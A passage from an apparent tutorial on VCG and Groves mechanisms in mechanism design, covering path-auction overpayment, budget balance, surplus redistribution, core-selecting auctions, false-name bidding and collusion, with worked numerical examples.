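Costs count as negative values. The route through Dora and Emil has a welfare of −5 and Finn's has −9, so the organiser chooses Dora and Emil. Without Dora's link, the organiser would have to use Finn's, and the others' welfare would be −9. With Dora's link, their welfare is −3, Emil's cost. Dora's payment is −9 − (−3) = −6, so she receives 6. Without Emil's link, the others' welfare would again be −9, and with it their welfare is −2, Dora's cost. Emil's payment is −9 − (−2) = −7, so he receives 7. Finn receives nothing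 because the others' welfare is −5 with or without him.

To find the others' best welfare without Dora, the organiser has to take Dora's link out of the network. If she removed only Dora's costs from the sum and kept using the link, the others' best welfare would be −3 in both cases, and Dora would receive nothing for a link that costs her 2. Nisan notes that the standard Clarke formula doesn't suit decisions that impose costs on the agents, and that the organiser should instead work out what would happen if the agent took no part.

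Karger and Nikolova, in *On the Expected Overpayment of VCG Mechanisms in Large Networks*, write the payment as the link's cost plus the amount by which the cost of the cheapest route would rise if the link were removed. Dora receives 2 + (9 − 5) = 6, and Emil receives 3 + (9 − 5) = 7.

The organiser pays 13 for a route that costs its owners 5. She would have paid less if she had bought Finn's link at its cost of 9.

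The bill is this high because the organiser pays for the same saving twice. Using Dora and Emil instead of Finn saves 4, and the whole saving disappears if either of them is missing, so each has a marginal contribution of 4. The organiser covers their combined cost of 5 and pays each of them another 4, for a total of 13.

The organiser pays each owner the most that owner could have demanded if the other had asked only for their own cost. If Emil asks for 3, Dora could ask for up to 6 before the organiser switched to Finn. If Dora asks for 2, Emil could ask for up to 7. They couldn't both ask for these amounts, because the total would be 13 and Finn would win, but the organiser pays both. If Dora owned both links, she would receive 9, so dividing the route between two owners costs the organiser an extra 4.

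The same double counting reduces the teacher's revenue from the speakers, because Ben and Cleo together raise welfare by 3 but each keeps 3. Double counting also occurs when news of a sale spreads along a chain of buyers, where the highest bidder may hear of the sale only if every buyer passes on the invitation.

The problem grows with the number of owners. If the cheapest route costs $c$, the best route that avoids it costs $c'$, and the cheapest route passes through $k$ separately owned links, the organiser pays

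$$c + k\,(c' - c),$$

provided that losing any one link would force her onto the alternative. For example, suppose a route has 100 links that cost 1 each, and a rival route costs 110. The rival is only ten percent dearer, but every link owner receives 1 + 10 = 11 and the bill is 1,100. Archer and Tardos (2002), in *Frugal path mechanisms*, pointed out that the payment could be many times the true cost even when there was an alternative that cost only slightly more. *First-Price Path Auctions* contrasts this with a simple auction, where the overpayment is smaller because the buyer doesn't owe a bonus to every agent on a path.

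Other truthful rules can't avoid the problem either. Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz, in *Frugality in Path Auctions*, proved that any truthful and individually rational rule for buying a route can face costs that force it to pay at least

$$c + \tfrac{1}{2}k\,(c' - c).$$

The proof relies on the fact that a truthful rule must pay each winner the highest price she could have asked for and still won. Take two separate routes, P and Q, with ten links each. Make ten versions of each route by raising the cost of one link by a small amount $\varepsilon$, a different link each time. Every version has the same total cost. Match each version of P with each version of Q, and let the rule choose the winner. The 100 matches produce 100 losses among 20 versions, so at least one version loses five or more matches. Suppose it is a version of Q.

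When this version of Q competes with the original P, in which no link has the extra cost, P wins, because it won with one link at a higher price and lowering that price can't make it lose. At least five of P's links could each have asked for $\varepsilon$ more and still won, so the rule must pay each of them $\varepsilon$ above cost. VCG would pay the extra $\varepsilon$ to all ten. So in the worst case, another truthful rule can at best halve VCG's premium.

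A buyer who knows how costs are distributed can pay much less on average than she would under VCG. Elkind and colleagues worked out the rule that minimises her expected payment. Under several natural distributions of costs, the VCG payment is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the true cost of a route with $n$ links, while the payment under the best rule exceeds the true cost by at most a logarithmic factor. To use this rule, she needs reliable information about costs before she sees any bids.

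### When the Clarke rule is individually rational and no-deficit

Ben loses 2 dollars on the heater, while Dora and Emil both make a profit. To see when an honest agent can lose, let $x_{-i}$ be the outcome that the organiser would choose without agent $i$. If this outcome is still possible when agent $i$ takes part, then $x^*$ has at least as high a total, so

$$u_i \;\ge\; \Big[v_i(x_{-i}) + \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x_{-i})\Big] - \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x_{-i}) = v_i(x_{-i}).$$

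An honest agent does at least as well as she would by staying silent and accepting what the others chose. If her value for that outcome is never negative, her utility can't be negative either, so the rule is individually rational. In *Individual Rationality and Budget Balance in VCG*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the condition that removing an agent never creates new outcomes "choice-set monotonicity". They call the condition that nobody has a negative value for an outcome chosen without her "no negative externalities".

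Bidders for the speakers meet both conditions, since a bidder who stays out gets nothing and pays nothing. The link owners do too, because a route chosen without Dora doesn't use her link and costs her nothing. The second condition fails in the heater example because Ada and Cleo would buy the heater without Ben's report, and it is worth −2 to him after his share of the cost. Reporting honestly leaves him no worse off than keeping quiet and paying his share, but he will leave the group if that lets him avoid paying.

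The organiser never has to pay an agent if, whenever one agent is removed, the others could still have an outcome at least as good for them as $x^*$. The pivot term is then at least as large as the others' welfare from $x^*$, so no payment is negative. Jackson and colleagues call this condition "no single-agent effect". It holds in an ordinary auction because removing a bidder only reduces competition. It also holds for the heater, because the group can buy it or not whoever is present. The condition applies only to the agents' payments, not to the organiser's own costs, so she avoids a deficit on the heater only if the agents' shares cover its price.

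The condition fails for the route, because every outcome without Dora's link leaves the others worse off. Suppose sending the data is worth 10 to the organiser. The route costs only 5, so the transaction is efficient, but the organiser pays 13 and loses 3.

Bergemann and colleagues write that VCG tends to produce a surplus when agents compete with one another and a deficit when they need one another. In their application, the retailer both takes part in the plan and runs the mechanism, so it covers any deficit itself. Suppose the usual way of ordering is worth 100 to the retailer and 50 to the supplier, and a joint plan would be worth 94 and 64. The plan adds 8 in total. The supplier pays the retailer 100 − 94 = 6 and ends with 58. The retailer ends with 94 + 6 = 100, the same as before, so the supplier keeps the whole gain.

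Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the retailer add a fixed activity fee to the supplier's payment. The fee doesn't depend on the supplier's report, so the supplier still does best by reporting honestly, and the chosen plan stays the same. But the retailer doesn't know in advance how much the supplier will gain, and the supplier will refuse to take part if the fee is higher than that gain.

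## Choosing the term an agent cannot influence

The activity fee that Bergemann and colleagues suggest is a change to $h_i$, the only part of a Groves payment that the organiser can change while keeping the rule efficient and truthful. She could also use this term to raise more money or to return some of it to the agents.

### Why only this term is free

Take any efficient, truthful rule and fix the reports of everyone except agent $i$. Whatever she pays, it fits the equation

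$$p_i = H_i - \sum_{j\neq i} b_j(x^*)$$

for some number $H_i$, which may so far depend on her own report. If she is honest, her utility is total welfare minus $H_i$.

If two of an agent's reports lead to the same outcome, they must have the same $H_i$, because otherwise she would always submit the cheaper one. To compare two reports that lead to different outcomes, change the first gradually into the second. Whenever the efficient outcome switches, the old and new outcomes have equal total welfare at that point. Suppose $H_i$ were a dollar higher after a switch. An agent whose true values lay just past the switch could report values from just before it, which would barely reduce total welfare and would lower $H_i$ by a dollar. She would gain by misreporting, so the rule would not be truthful. Therefore $H_i$ stays the same at every switch, and her report has no effect on it.

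In the metronome sale, Ben bids 8, so Ada wins if she bids more than 8 and loses if she bids less. She must therefore pay exactly 8 dollars more if she wins than if she loses. The teacher can add the same fee to both payments or subtract the same refund from both, but the amount can depend only on Ben's and Cleo's bids.

The proof requires a gradual path between any two sets of values. Suppose everyone knows that the metronome is worth either 4 or 10 to Ada. With Ben at 8, the teacher can charge her 9 for winning and nothing for losing. Ada still reports honestly either way, but this is not a Groves payment, which would make her pay 8 more for winning than for losing.

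Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that Groves payments are the only truthful ones for an efficient rule when agents may have any values. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that this still holds for much smaller sets of possible values, as long as they are "smoothly connected", meaning that a smooth path through possible values links any two of them. Every convex set, meaning one that contains all mixtures of any two of its members, meets this condition. An example is a bidder whose value could be any number from 0 to 100. Holmström also gave an example in which Groves payments are not the only truthful ones, because one agent's value has a kink at the decision that the rule picks. Any lie then lowers her payoff by enough that the organiser can add a small bonus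 for higher reports without giving her a reason to lie.

According to Yoon's *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020), Carbajal found a necessary and sufficient condition for Groves mechanisms to be unique in 2010. Yoon extended the result to groups that make repeated decisions while their members' values change. Holmström regarded uniqueness as bad news because Groves payments need not add up to zero, and restricting agents' possible values usually gives the designer no better alternative.

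These results take efficiency as given. In 1979 Kevin Roberts asked which other decision rules an organiser could make truthful by choosing suitable payments. He proved that if agents may have any values and the rule can pick at least three outcomes, she must choose the outcome that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\, b_i(x) + c(x),$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the bonuses $c(x)$ are fixed in advance. She can favour some agents or some outcomes, but she gets no fundamentally different rule by giving up efficiency. If Ben's bid counts double in the metronome sale, his 8 counts as 16 and beats Ada's 10. He pays 5, the bid at which he would tie with her.

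Roberts's theorem does not cover ordinary auctions, because each bidder cares only about what she gets herself. When one item is for sale, the seller can use any rule under which raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser. The seller makes the rule truthful by charging the winner the lowest bid that would still have won.

### Raising the most revenue

Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, describe the remaining freedom as a refund on top of VCG:

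$$p_i = p_i^{\text{VCG}} - r_i(b_{-i}).$$

In an ordinary auction, a seller who wants a truthful, efficient and individually rational rule cannot charge a fee (a negative refund). A bidder who values the item at zero ends up with only her refund, so it can't be negative. Since a bidder's refund doesn't depend on her own value, it can't be negative at any other value either. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, states that for identical items, a Groves rule is individually rational only if it leaves every bidder at least as well off as the Vickrey auction does. The seller therefore cannot collect more than the Vickrey auction would on any set of bids.

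Krishna and Perry's *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998) extended this to rules under which honesty is best only on average. If agents' values are independent and come from a convex set, a generalised version of VCG earns the organiser the highest expected revenue of all efficient rules in which agents are willing to report honestly and take part.

The proof rests on payoff equivalence. If two rules both make truthful reporting optimal and always make the same decisions, an agent's expected utilities under them differ by a constant that doesn't depend on her values. With the decisions fixed, the organiser can therefore only raise or lower an agent's expected utility by the same amount for all her values. The organiser earns the most by lowering it until the agent is only just willing to take part when her values give her the least to gain.

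In most auctions that agent is a bidder with a value of 0, who already gains nothing under VCG, so the standard payments are the best available. But suppose the teacher has only one possible buyer for the piano and knows he values it at between 50 and 100 dollars. Standard VCG gives him the piano for nothing, because he displaces nobody. The generalised version compares him with a buyer who values it at 50, instead of with no buyer, and charges him 50. He always accepts, so the sale is still efficient.

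A reserve price can earn more than VCG, as in the earlier example with two bidders, but only by giving up efficiency. Some sellers care more about efficiency than revenue. Krishna and Perry cite the sale of American radio licences, where Congress required the regulator to ensure "efficient and intensive use" of the spectrum and revenue came second.

### Balancing the budget exactly

A seller keeps whatever an auction brings in. Suppose instead that Ada, Ben and Cleo own the metronome jointly and want to decide who gets it. Ada's 8 dollars would have to leave the group, because a Groves payment can't simply go to the other two. If all three shared it equally, Ben could raise his share from 2.67 to 3.33 dollars by bidding 9.99 instead of 8, without winning.

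Could some cleverer choice of $h_i$ make the payments cancel out? Under a Groves rule, each honest agent's utility is total welfare $W$ minus $h_i$. For $n$ agents to share exactly $W$ between them, the terms must satisfy

$$\sum_i h_i(b_{-i}) = (n-1)\,W(b)$$

for every set of bids. With only Ada and Ben, the right-hand side is the higher bid. Write $h_A$ for Ada's term, which depends on Ben's bid, and $h_B$ for Ben's, which depends on hers, and let each bid be either 0 or 10:

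| Ada's bid | Ben's bid | What balance requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $h_A(0) + h_B(0) = 0$ |
| 10 | 0 | $h_A(0) + h_B(10) = 10$ |
| 0 | 10 | $h_A(10) + h_B(0) = 10$ |
| 10 | 10 | $h_A(10) + h_B(10) = 10$ |

The first and last rows add up to 10. The two middle rows contain the same four terms but add up to 20, so no choice of $h_A$ and $h_B$ works. A similar sum, with alternating signs, rules out balance for any number of bidders. An efficient rule that is truthful whatever others report cannot, in general, also balance the budget exactly. This result is called the Green-Laffont impossibility theorem.

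### Paying for the expected externality

The organiser can balance the budget if she settles for honesty that is best on average. Csóka (2026), in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, describes the classical way to do this, the AGV mechanism, which economists name after Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. It pays each agent the externality that her report would be expected to have, before anyone looks at the other reports. If $G_i(b_i)$ is the expected change in the others' welfare when agent $i$ reports $b_i$, her payment is

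$$p_i = -G_i(b_i) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} G_k(b_k).$$

The other agents pay for each agent's $G$ in equal shares, so the payments always add up to zero. An agent's report affects the $G$ she receives but not the shares she pays. Receiving $G$ makes her expected utility rise and fall with expected total welfare, so honesty is best for her if the others are honest and everyone has the right probabilities.

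Csóka's example can be applied to buying a carpet for the practice room. Each of the three friends values the carpet at either 10 or −6, net of their share of the cost, with equal probability and independently of the others. They should buy it if at least two of them value it at 10. Before anyone reports, Ben and Cleo's expected total welfare is 6. If Ada reports −6, the group buys the carpet only when both Ben and Cleo want it. This has probability 1/4 and gives them a total of 20, so their expected welfare is 5 and Ada's $G$ is −1. If she reports 10, their expected welfare is 7 and her $G$ is 1.

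Suppose Ada and Ben report −6 and Cleo reports 10. The group doesn't buy the carpet, and Ada and Ben each pay Cleo a dollar. If only Ada reports −6, the group buys it, and she pays a dollar to each of the others.

Honesty is no longer the best choice in every case. When the carpet is worth −6 to Ada, honesty saves her 4 dollars if Ben and Cleo disagree, because it prevents the purchase. If they agree, her report can't change the decision, and reporting 10 would gain her 2 dollars. The two cases are equally likely, so honesty is better by a dollar on average, but she would lie if she learned that Ben and Cleo agreed.

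The mechanism has other weaknesses. An honest Ada who values the carpet at −6 expects to lose 2.50, so she would stay away if she could do so at no cost. The organiser also needs reliable probabilities, which VCG doesn't require. Csóka adds that the mechanism can have inefficient equilibria and that agents can gain by colluding. Suppose the carpet is worth −6 to Ada and 10 to Ben, and both report 10. Their combined utility rises from 1 to 6 if Cleo reports −6, and from 3 to 4 if she reports 10. In the first case the group buys a carpet worth −2 to them in total.

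Csóka prefers an alternative that handles the reports one at a time. If a report raises another agent's expected utility, that agent pays the reporter the increase, and if it lowers it, the reporter pays that agent the decrease. The payments still balance. In the carpet example, an honest agent expects a utility of 3 before learning her own value, however the others behave. This protects her from collusion, but the organiser still needs the probabilities.

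### Trade between a buyer and a seller

The budget problem is worse when agents can refuse to take part. Suppose Ben owns the metronome, which is worth 4 dollars to him and 10 to Ada. Under VCG, Ada pays the 4 dollars that Ben gives up, and Ben receives the 10 dollars that the metronome is worth to Ada. The organiser is 6 dollars short, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, no rule can be efficient, honest, acceptable to both sides and free of outside subsidy. This holds even if honesty only has to be best on average. Bergemann and colleagues note that an organiser can have any three of these properties if she gives up the fourth.

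Krishna and Perry derived the theorem from their revenue result. An efficient rule that people willingly join can balance its budget if and only if generalised VCG makes an expected surplus, because no other such rule raises more. Suppose the seller's and buyer's values for the metronome are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. VCG loses the whole gain from every trade, which averages 16.67 dollars counting pairs that don't trade. The organiser can't recover any of it through fees, because a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a value of 100 have nothing to gain from taking part.

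She could instead fix the price at 50 and let the two trade if both agree. This is truthful, balanced and individually rational, but they miss every efficient trade in which both values lie on the same side of 50. The average gain falls by a quarter, to 12.50.

It matters that the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap. If everyone knew that the buyer's value was at least 60 and the seller's at most 40, both would always accept a price of 50. Generalised VCG would charge the buyer 60 and pay the seller 40, leaving a surplus of 20.

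Krishna and Perry use the theorem to argue that a government privatising assets has reason to sell them to the buyers who value them most, rather than maximise revenue and rely on resale to correct the allocation. Resales would often be private bargains between a few parties, each unsure what the asset is worth to the other, and such bargaining is unlikely to be efficient. A similar conflict between revenue and efficiency appears when a seller pays buyers to invite others.

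Starting ownership also affects what is possible. Guo and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Cramton and others, which gives the exact condition under which partners can dissolve a partnership efficiently when honesty must again be each partner's best choice on average.

### Returning the surplus to the agents

A group can keep full truthfulness and efficiency and still return most of the money. Guo and colleagues mention airlines dividing take-off slots as a case where nobody should profit from the payments. Martin Bailey proposed a way to refund them in 1997, and Ruggiero Cavallo developed a version in 2006 that is equivalent in ordinary auctions.

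To find an agent's refund, the organiser asks how low total VCG revenue could go if that agent changed her report and the others kept theirs. The agent receives $1/n$ of this minimum. Since her own report doesn't affect it, she still has no reason to lie. In a single-item sale, the minimum is the second-highest bid among the others. With bids of 10, 8 and 5, the refunds are as follows:

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total |
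|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | 10 | 8 | 5 | |
| VCG payment | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Second-highest bid among the others | 5 | 5 | 8 | |
| Refund | 5/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 | 6 |
| Final utility | 11/3 | 5/3 | 8/3 | 8 |

The three friends get back 6 of the 8 dollars collected. The other 2 must go to an outsider or be thrown away. The refunds cannot exceed the revenue, because they add up to the average of the agents' minimums, and each minimum is at most the actual revenue. In a single-item sale, the amount left over is $2/n$ times the gap between the second- and third-highest bids.

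The rule needs at least three bidders, and it can look unfair. Ben values the metronome more than Cleo does but ends up with a dollar less. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026), in *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, point out that the second-highest bidder may envy the third-highest in this way. They show that a seller can share profits without causing envy if she decides how many units to produce after seeing the bids and successive units have at least three different costs. *Redistribution Mechanism on Networks* (2019) finds that Cavallo's version can run a deficit on a network and discourages buyers from inviting others, because the newcomers would share in the refunds.

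Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the rule that comes closest to a balanced budget in the worst case, measured by the share of VCG payments returned to agents. Moulin independently found the same rule for single-item sales, although he compared the money not returned to agents with total welfare. He objected to the share-of-payments measure because VCG revenue can be tiny compared with welfare, so a large percentage of it may not matter much.

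For one item and $n$ bidders, Moulin's optimal rule never wastes more than $(n-1)/(2^{n-1}-1)$ of total welfare:

| Bidders | Most that Bailey-Cavallo can waste | Most that the optimal rule can waste |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 43% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 7 | 29% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 2% |

The optimal rule and Bailey-Cavallo are identical with three bidders. With four, the optimal rule refunds each bidder $2/7$ of the second-highest bid among the others minus $1/7$ of the third-highest. For bids of 10, 8, 0 and 0, it returns 4.57 of the 8 dollars collected, while Bailey-Cavallo returns 4. But for bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the optimal rule returns 5 dollars and Bailey-Cavallo returns 6.50. A group that expects bids to be close together may therefore prefer Bailey-Cavallo.

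Refunds become harder when there are nearly as many items as agents. If the three friends had two metronomes, Ada and Ben would pay 5 dollars each, and Moulin proved that no individually rational refund rule could improve on VCG's worst case. A rule that drops individual rationality can return 5.20 of the 10 dollars on these bids. But if Ada bid 10 and the other two bid nothing, Ben and Cleo would each owe 2 dollars under that rule, even though only one of them would get the second metronome and neither values it. According to Moulin, waste disappears quickly as the group grows if there are clearly fewer than half as many items as agents, but individually rational rules always leave some waste if there are clearly more than half as many.

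Choosing this term is harder still for shared projects. Any of the three friends could have brought the tax on the heater down to zero by reporting a suitable value, so the Bailey-Cavallo refund is zero for all of them. Guo and colleagues proved that when members pay equal shares of the cost, no other no-deficit Groves rule is better for the group than VCG on some sets of reports without being worse on others. When the shares are unequal, such rules exist. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) reports that for shared projects, researchers had found worst-case optimal rules only for three agents and for groups whose size approaches infinity.

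Guo and colleagues note that agents can sometimes gain more under rules outside the Groves family. Moulin describes one for several items, in which one agent gets an item without bidding and keeps the proceeds from auctioning the rest. With a single metronome, the friends could draw lots for who stands aside and collects the money while the other two bid. This rule is truthful and individually rational, and no money leaves the group. If Ben or Cleo stands aside, Ada gets the metronome and total welfare is 10 dollars. If Ada stands aside, Ben gets it and total welfare is 8. The average is 9.33 dollars, compared with 8 under the Bailey-Cavallo rule, even though the metronome doesn't always go to Ada, who values it most.

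## Checking whether the mechanism suits an application

Sellers rarely use VCG to sell several different items at once. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom doubt that complexity is the reason and blame VCG's other weaknesses, especially its low revenue. They point out that Chile buys school milk and London buys bus services through auctions that accept bids on packages. Most of VCG's other weaknesses depend on what the bidders want and what they can conceal, so an organiser can check for them before adopting it.

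### Low revenue

In a second version of the two-speaker example, Ada still offers 10 dollars for the pair and nothing for one speaker, but the left speaker is now worth 10 dollars to Ben and the right one is worth 10 dollars to Cleo. Ben and Cleo win one each, for a total welfare of 20 dollars. The others get a total value of 10 dollars whether or not Ben takes part, so he pays nothing. Cleo pays nothing for the same reason. The teacher therefore receives no money for the speakers, although Ada offered 10 dollars for the pair.

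The seller would earn more with fewer bidders. Without Cleo, Ada and Ben would tie, and the winner would pay 10. Revenue can also fall when a bid rises. If Cleo bid 3, Ben would pay 10 − 3 = 7, and each additional dollar she bid would lower his price by a dollar.

Day and Milgrom (2007) point out in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions* that a seller could exploit this by disqualifying Cleo after seeing the bids. Sellers can often do this because many finish checking bidders' finances only after the bidding ends. Ausubel and Milgrom add that the rule discourages useful mergers. If Ben and Cleo bid as one buyer, they would pay 10 dollars instead of nothing, so they would merge only if owning both speakers together added more than 10 dollars of value.

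The warning sign is a bidder like Ada, who needs a combination of items. If she would instead pay $5 for either speaker and $10 for both, Ben would pay the $5 that his speaker is worth to her. Cleo would also pay $5, so the teacher would collect $10.

Revenue can also fall to zero when there is little competition. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) gives the example of three identical licences and two buyers who want one each. Neither buyer displaces the other, so both pay nothing.

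A reserve price helps in both cases. If the teacher sets a reserve of 5 dollars for each speaker, Ben and Cleo each pay 5 dollars. Honest bidding stays optimal, as in the sale of one item, but a high reserve can leave the speakers unsold.

### Outcomes in the core

Economists often judge whether revenue is too low by asking whether the outcome is in the *core*. An outcome is in the core if no group, made up of the seller and some of the bidders, could do better by trading among themselves. Let $u_0$ be the seller's revenue and $W(S)$ the highest welfare that a set of bidders $S$ could get from the seller's items. The core then requires, for every $S$,

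$$u_0 + \sum_{i\in S} u_i \;\ge\; W(S).$$

In the speaker sale, the teacher and Ada both end with 0, but they could create 10 dollars of value by themselves. If the teacher sold Ada the pair for 5 dollars, both would be better off, so the VCG outcome is not in the core. To prevent any such deal, Ben and Cleo would have to pay at least 10 dollars between them.

Ausubel and Milgrom proved that VCG gives each bidder the most she could get in any core outcome, which is her marginal contribution. If she got more, the seller and the other bidders would do better without her. But the bidders often can't all get their highest core payoffs at once. When they can't, the VCG outcome lies outside the core and the seller earns less than in any core outcome.

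Whether they can depends on how much welfare falls when several bidders leave together. Removing Ben lowers welfare by 10, and so does removing Cleo. Removing both lowers it by only 10, because Ada then takes the pair. Maniyar cites a result by Bikhchandani and Ostroy that the VCG outcome is in the core if and only if removing any group of bidders lowers welfare by at least the sum of the reductions from removing each member alone.

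An organiser can't test this before she has the bids, so she needs a condition on what bidders might want. Items are *substitutes* for a bidder if a higher price for one item never makes her want less of another. A and B are not substitutes for Ada, because if A becomes too expensive she has no use for B. Ausubel and Milgrom proved that if items are substitutes for every bidder, the VCG outcome is in the core whichever bidders take part. Every bidder then competes with every other, so a newcomer adds less value to a large group than to a small one, because the others in a large group would be willing to pay more for the items she takes.

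Conversely, if the seller can't rule out even one bidder whose values fail the test, then some values for the other bidders will lead to low revenue and to the manipulations described below. This holds even if the other bidders value every bundle at the sum of their values for its items.

### What core-selecting auctions give up

A *core-selecting* auction always picks an outcome that is in the core according to the reported values. Ben and Cleo must then pay 10 dollars between them, and the auction needs a rule for dividing that total. Maniyar describes a rule by Day and Cramton that takes the lowest total payment the core allows and chooses the split closest to the VCG payments. Under this rule, Ben and Cleo pay 5 dollars each.

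Reporting truthfully is no longer a best strategy. Suppose Ben reports 4 instead of 10. The VCG payments become 0 for him and 6 for Cleo, and the rule adds 2 to each to bring the total to 10. Ben now pays 2 instead of 5, and Cleo pays 8 instead of 5. But if Cleo also reports 4, their bids total 8, which is less than Ada's 10, so Ada gets the pair and welfare falls from 20 to 10.

Day and Milgrom showed that the core-selecting auctions with the lowest revenue give bidders the least incentive to misreport. In these auctions, revenue never falls when a bid rises, and bidders pay the VCG payments whenever the VCG outcome is in the core. Maniyar shows that, for a broad class of possible values, an efficient and truthful auction whose outcome is always in the core must charge exactly the VCG payments. No such auction exists if the VCG outcome can fall outside the core, so a seller who expects bidders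 like Ada has to choose between truthfulness and competitive revenue.

### Bidding under false names

Suppose Cleo isn't interested, and the two speakers are worth 8 dollars to Ben as a pair. He should lose to Ada's 10, but instead he enters twice, once as himself and once as an invented bidder called Max. Ben bids 10 on A and Max bids 10 on B. These are the bids from the first example, so both names win and neither pays anything. Ben gains 8 dollars, and the teacher loses the 8 that Ada would have paid her.

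*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows that bidding under several names can also benefit a bidder who would have won honestly. If each of two items is worth 7 to him and a rival offers 12 for the pair, he pays 12 under one name. If he uses two names, each bidding 7 for one item, he pays 12 − 7 = 5 per item, or 10 in total.

No efficient auction can be both truthful and immune to false names if it never leaves an honest bidder worse off. Suppose such an auction existed, and Ada valued items A and B together at 12, while Ben valued A at 7 and Cleo valued B at 7. Efficiency requires Ben and Cleo to win. Ben can't pay more than about 5, because a bidder who valued A at just over 5 would also win and would never pay more than that value, so Ben could pay less by copying that bid. The same is true of Cleo.

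If one buyer, Gus, replaces Ben and Cleo and values each speaker at 7, he must win both and pay at most about 10. Otherwise he would enter under two names. But then a buyer who values each speaker at 5.50 could also bid 7 for each and get a pair worth 11 to her for about 10. With a truthful bid she should lose to Ada's 12, so she gains by lying and the auction isn't truthful.

Bidders cannot gain by using false names in VCG if every bidder adds no more value to a larger group than to a smaller one. This is always true when items are substitutes, as in a sale of identical units where nobody values an extra unit more than the one before. The condition must hold for every value a bidder may report, even an untruthful one, because one bidder's report could make a false name profitable for someone else.

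Where the condition fails, the seller can verify identities or give up some efficiency, for example by selling everything as one lot, which leaves nothing to split between names. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a false-name-proof rule that achieved higher welfare than a single lot in simulations. Core-selecting auctions also remove the gain from extra names. In one, Ben and Max would have to pay at least 10 dollars for speakers worth 8 to Ben. Day and Milgrom showed that the core-selecting auctions are exactly the efficient ones in which no bidder can use extra names to earn more than a single VCG bid would bring.

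Checking bidders' names may not be enough to reveal links between them. According to Day and Milgrom, several large companies in American spectrum auctions, including AT&T and T-Mobile, have at times had contracts with, or financial interests in, more than one bidder in the same auction.

### Agreements among losing bidders

Two real bidders can gain in the same way Ben did with an invented bidder. Suppose Ben and Cleo each value a speaker at 4 dollars, so that together they should lose to Ada. If both bid 10, each gets a speaker for free and gains 4 dollars. Losing bidders can't do this when only one item is for sale, because whoever outbid the winner would pay more than the item is worth to them.

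The agreement carries some risk. If Cleo goes back to bidding 4, Ben still wins but pays 10 − 4 = 6 for a speaker worth 4. But she has no reason to go back, since she gets her speaker free with either bid. Neither can gain by breaking the agreement.

Bidders can reach a bad outcome without any agreement, because honest bidding is a best strategy for each of them but not the only equilibrium. Csóka gives a second-price auction in which the first bidder's value is 0 or 2 and the second's is 1 or 3. If the second always bids 3, the first gains nothing by bidding above 0, and if the first always bids 0, the second has no reason to change. When the values are 2 and 1, the item then goes to the second bidder, who values it less.

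When the items are identical and each bidder wants one, colluders lower their bids instead of raising them. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, proved that under VCG this collusion can reduce welfare and revenue but never hurts the honest bidders. If all values come from the same distribution, adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders restores expected welfare to at least its collusion-free level. For sellers who can't attract more bidders, they propose using software to predict who is colluding, then setting a single price based only on the remaining bidders' bids. This rule is truthful for everyone if the predictions are right. When they are wrong, missing a colluder does less harm than wrongly flagging an honest bidder.

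### When the best outcome is hard to compute

With 20 different items there are more than a million possible packages. Finding the best way to divide the items is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. VCG must also solve the problem again with each winner left out, to calculate the payments. Using a quick approximate method instead usually makes the mechanism no longer truthful.

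Suppose Ada bids 10 for speakers A and B together, Ben bids 8 for A and Cleo bids 7 for B. The organiser takes a shortcut by accepting the highest bid, then the next highest that still fits, and so on. Ada gets both speakers, for a welfare of 10, although giving A to Ben and B to Cleo would have produced 15. If the organiser applies the VCG formula to the shortcut's results, Ada pays 15 − 0 = 15 for speakers worth 10 to her. Ben can also gain by lying. If he bids 11, the shortcut gives A to him and B to Cleo, and he pays 10 − 7 = 3 for a speaker worth 8.

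Ben's lie raises welfare from 10 to 15. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) explains that this is typical. VCG payments make each agent gain when total welfare rises, so the only reason to lie is to make a poor method choose a better outcome. But agents who each try to do this have to guess what the others will report, which makes the result unpredictable.

Nearly every approximate method is provably not truthful when combined with VCG payments. A method is called reasonable if it always gives an item that only one agent wants to that agent. In a sale of several items, a reasonable method is truthful with VCG payments only if it optimises exactly. For a large class of problems where the aim is to minimise cost, such as buying a route, any approximate method that is truthful with VCG payments will sometimes choose an outcome arbitrarily far from the best.

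The mechanism stays truthful if the organiser limits the possible outcomes before she sees the reports and always finds the exact best one among those that remain. For example, she could decide to sell everything as one lot. Ada would then win the speakers for 8 dollars, and nobody could gain by lying, but the outcome with 15 dollars of welfare would no longer be possible.

Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second chance" mechanism for organisers who want to keep their shortcut. Each agent reports her values and may add an appeal, which suggests different figures to run the shortcut on. Ben would report 8 honestly and suggest a second run with his bid at 11. The organiser judges both results by the reported values and keeps the better one, which is worth 15. An agent could still gain from a lie she hadn't thought of, but she can use the appeal to test any lie she knows about.

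### Budgets

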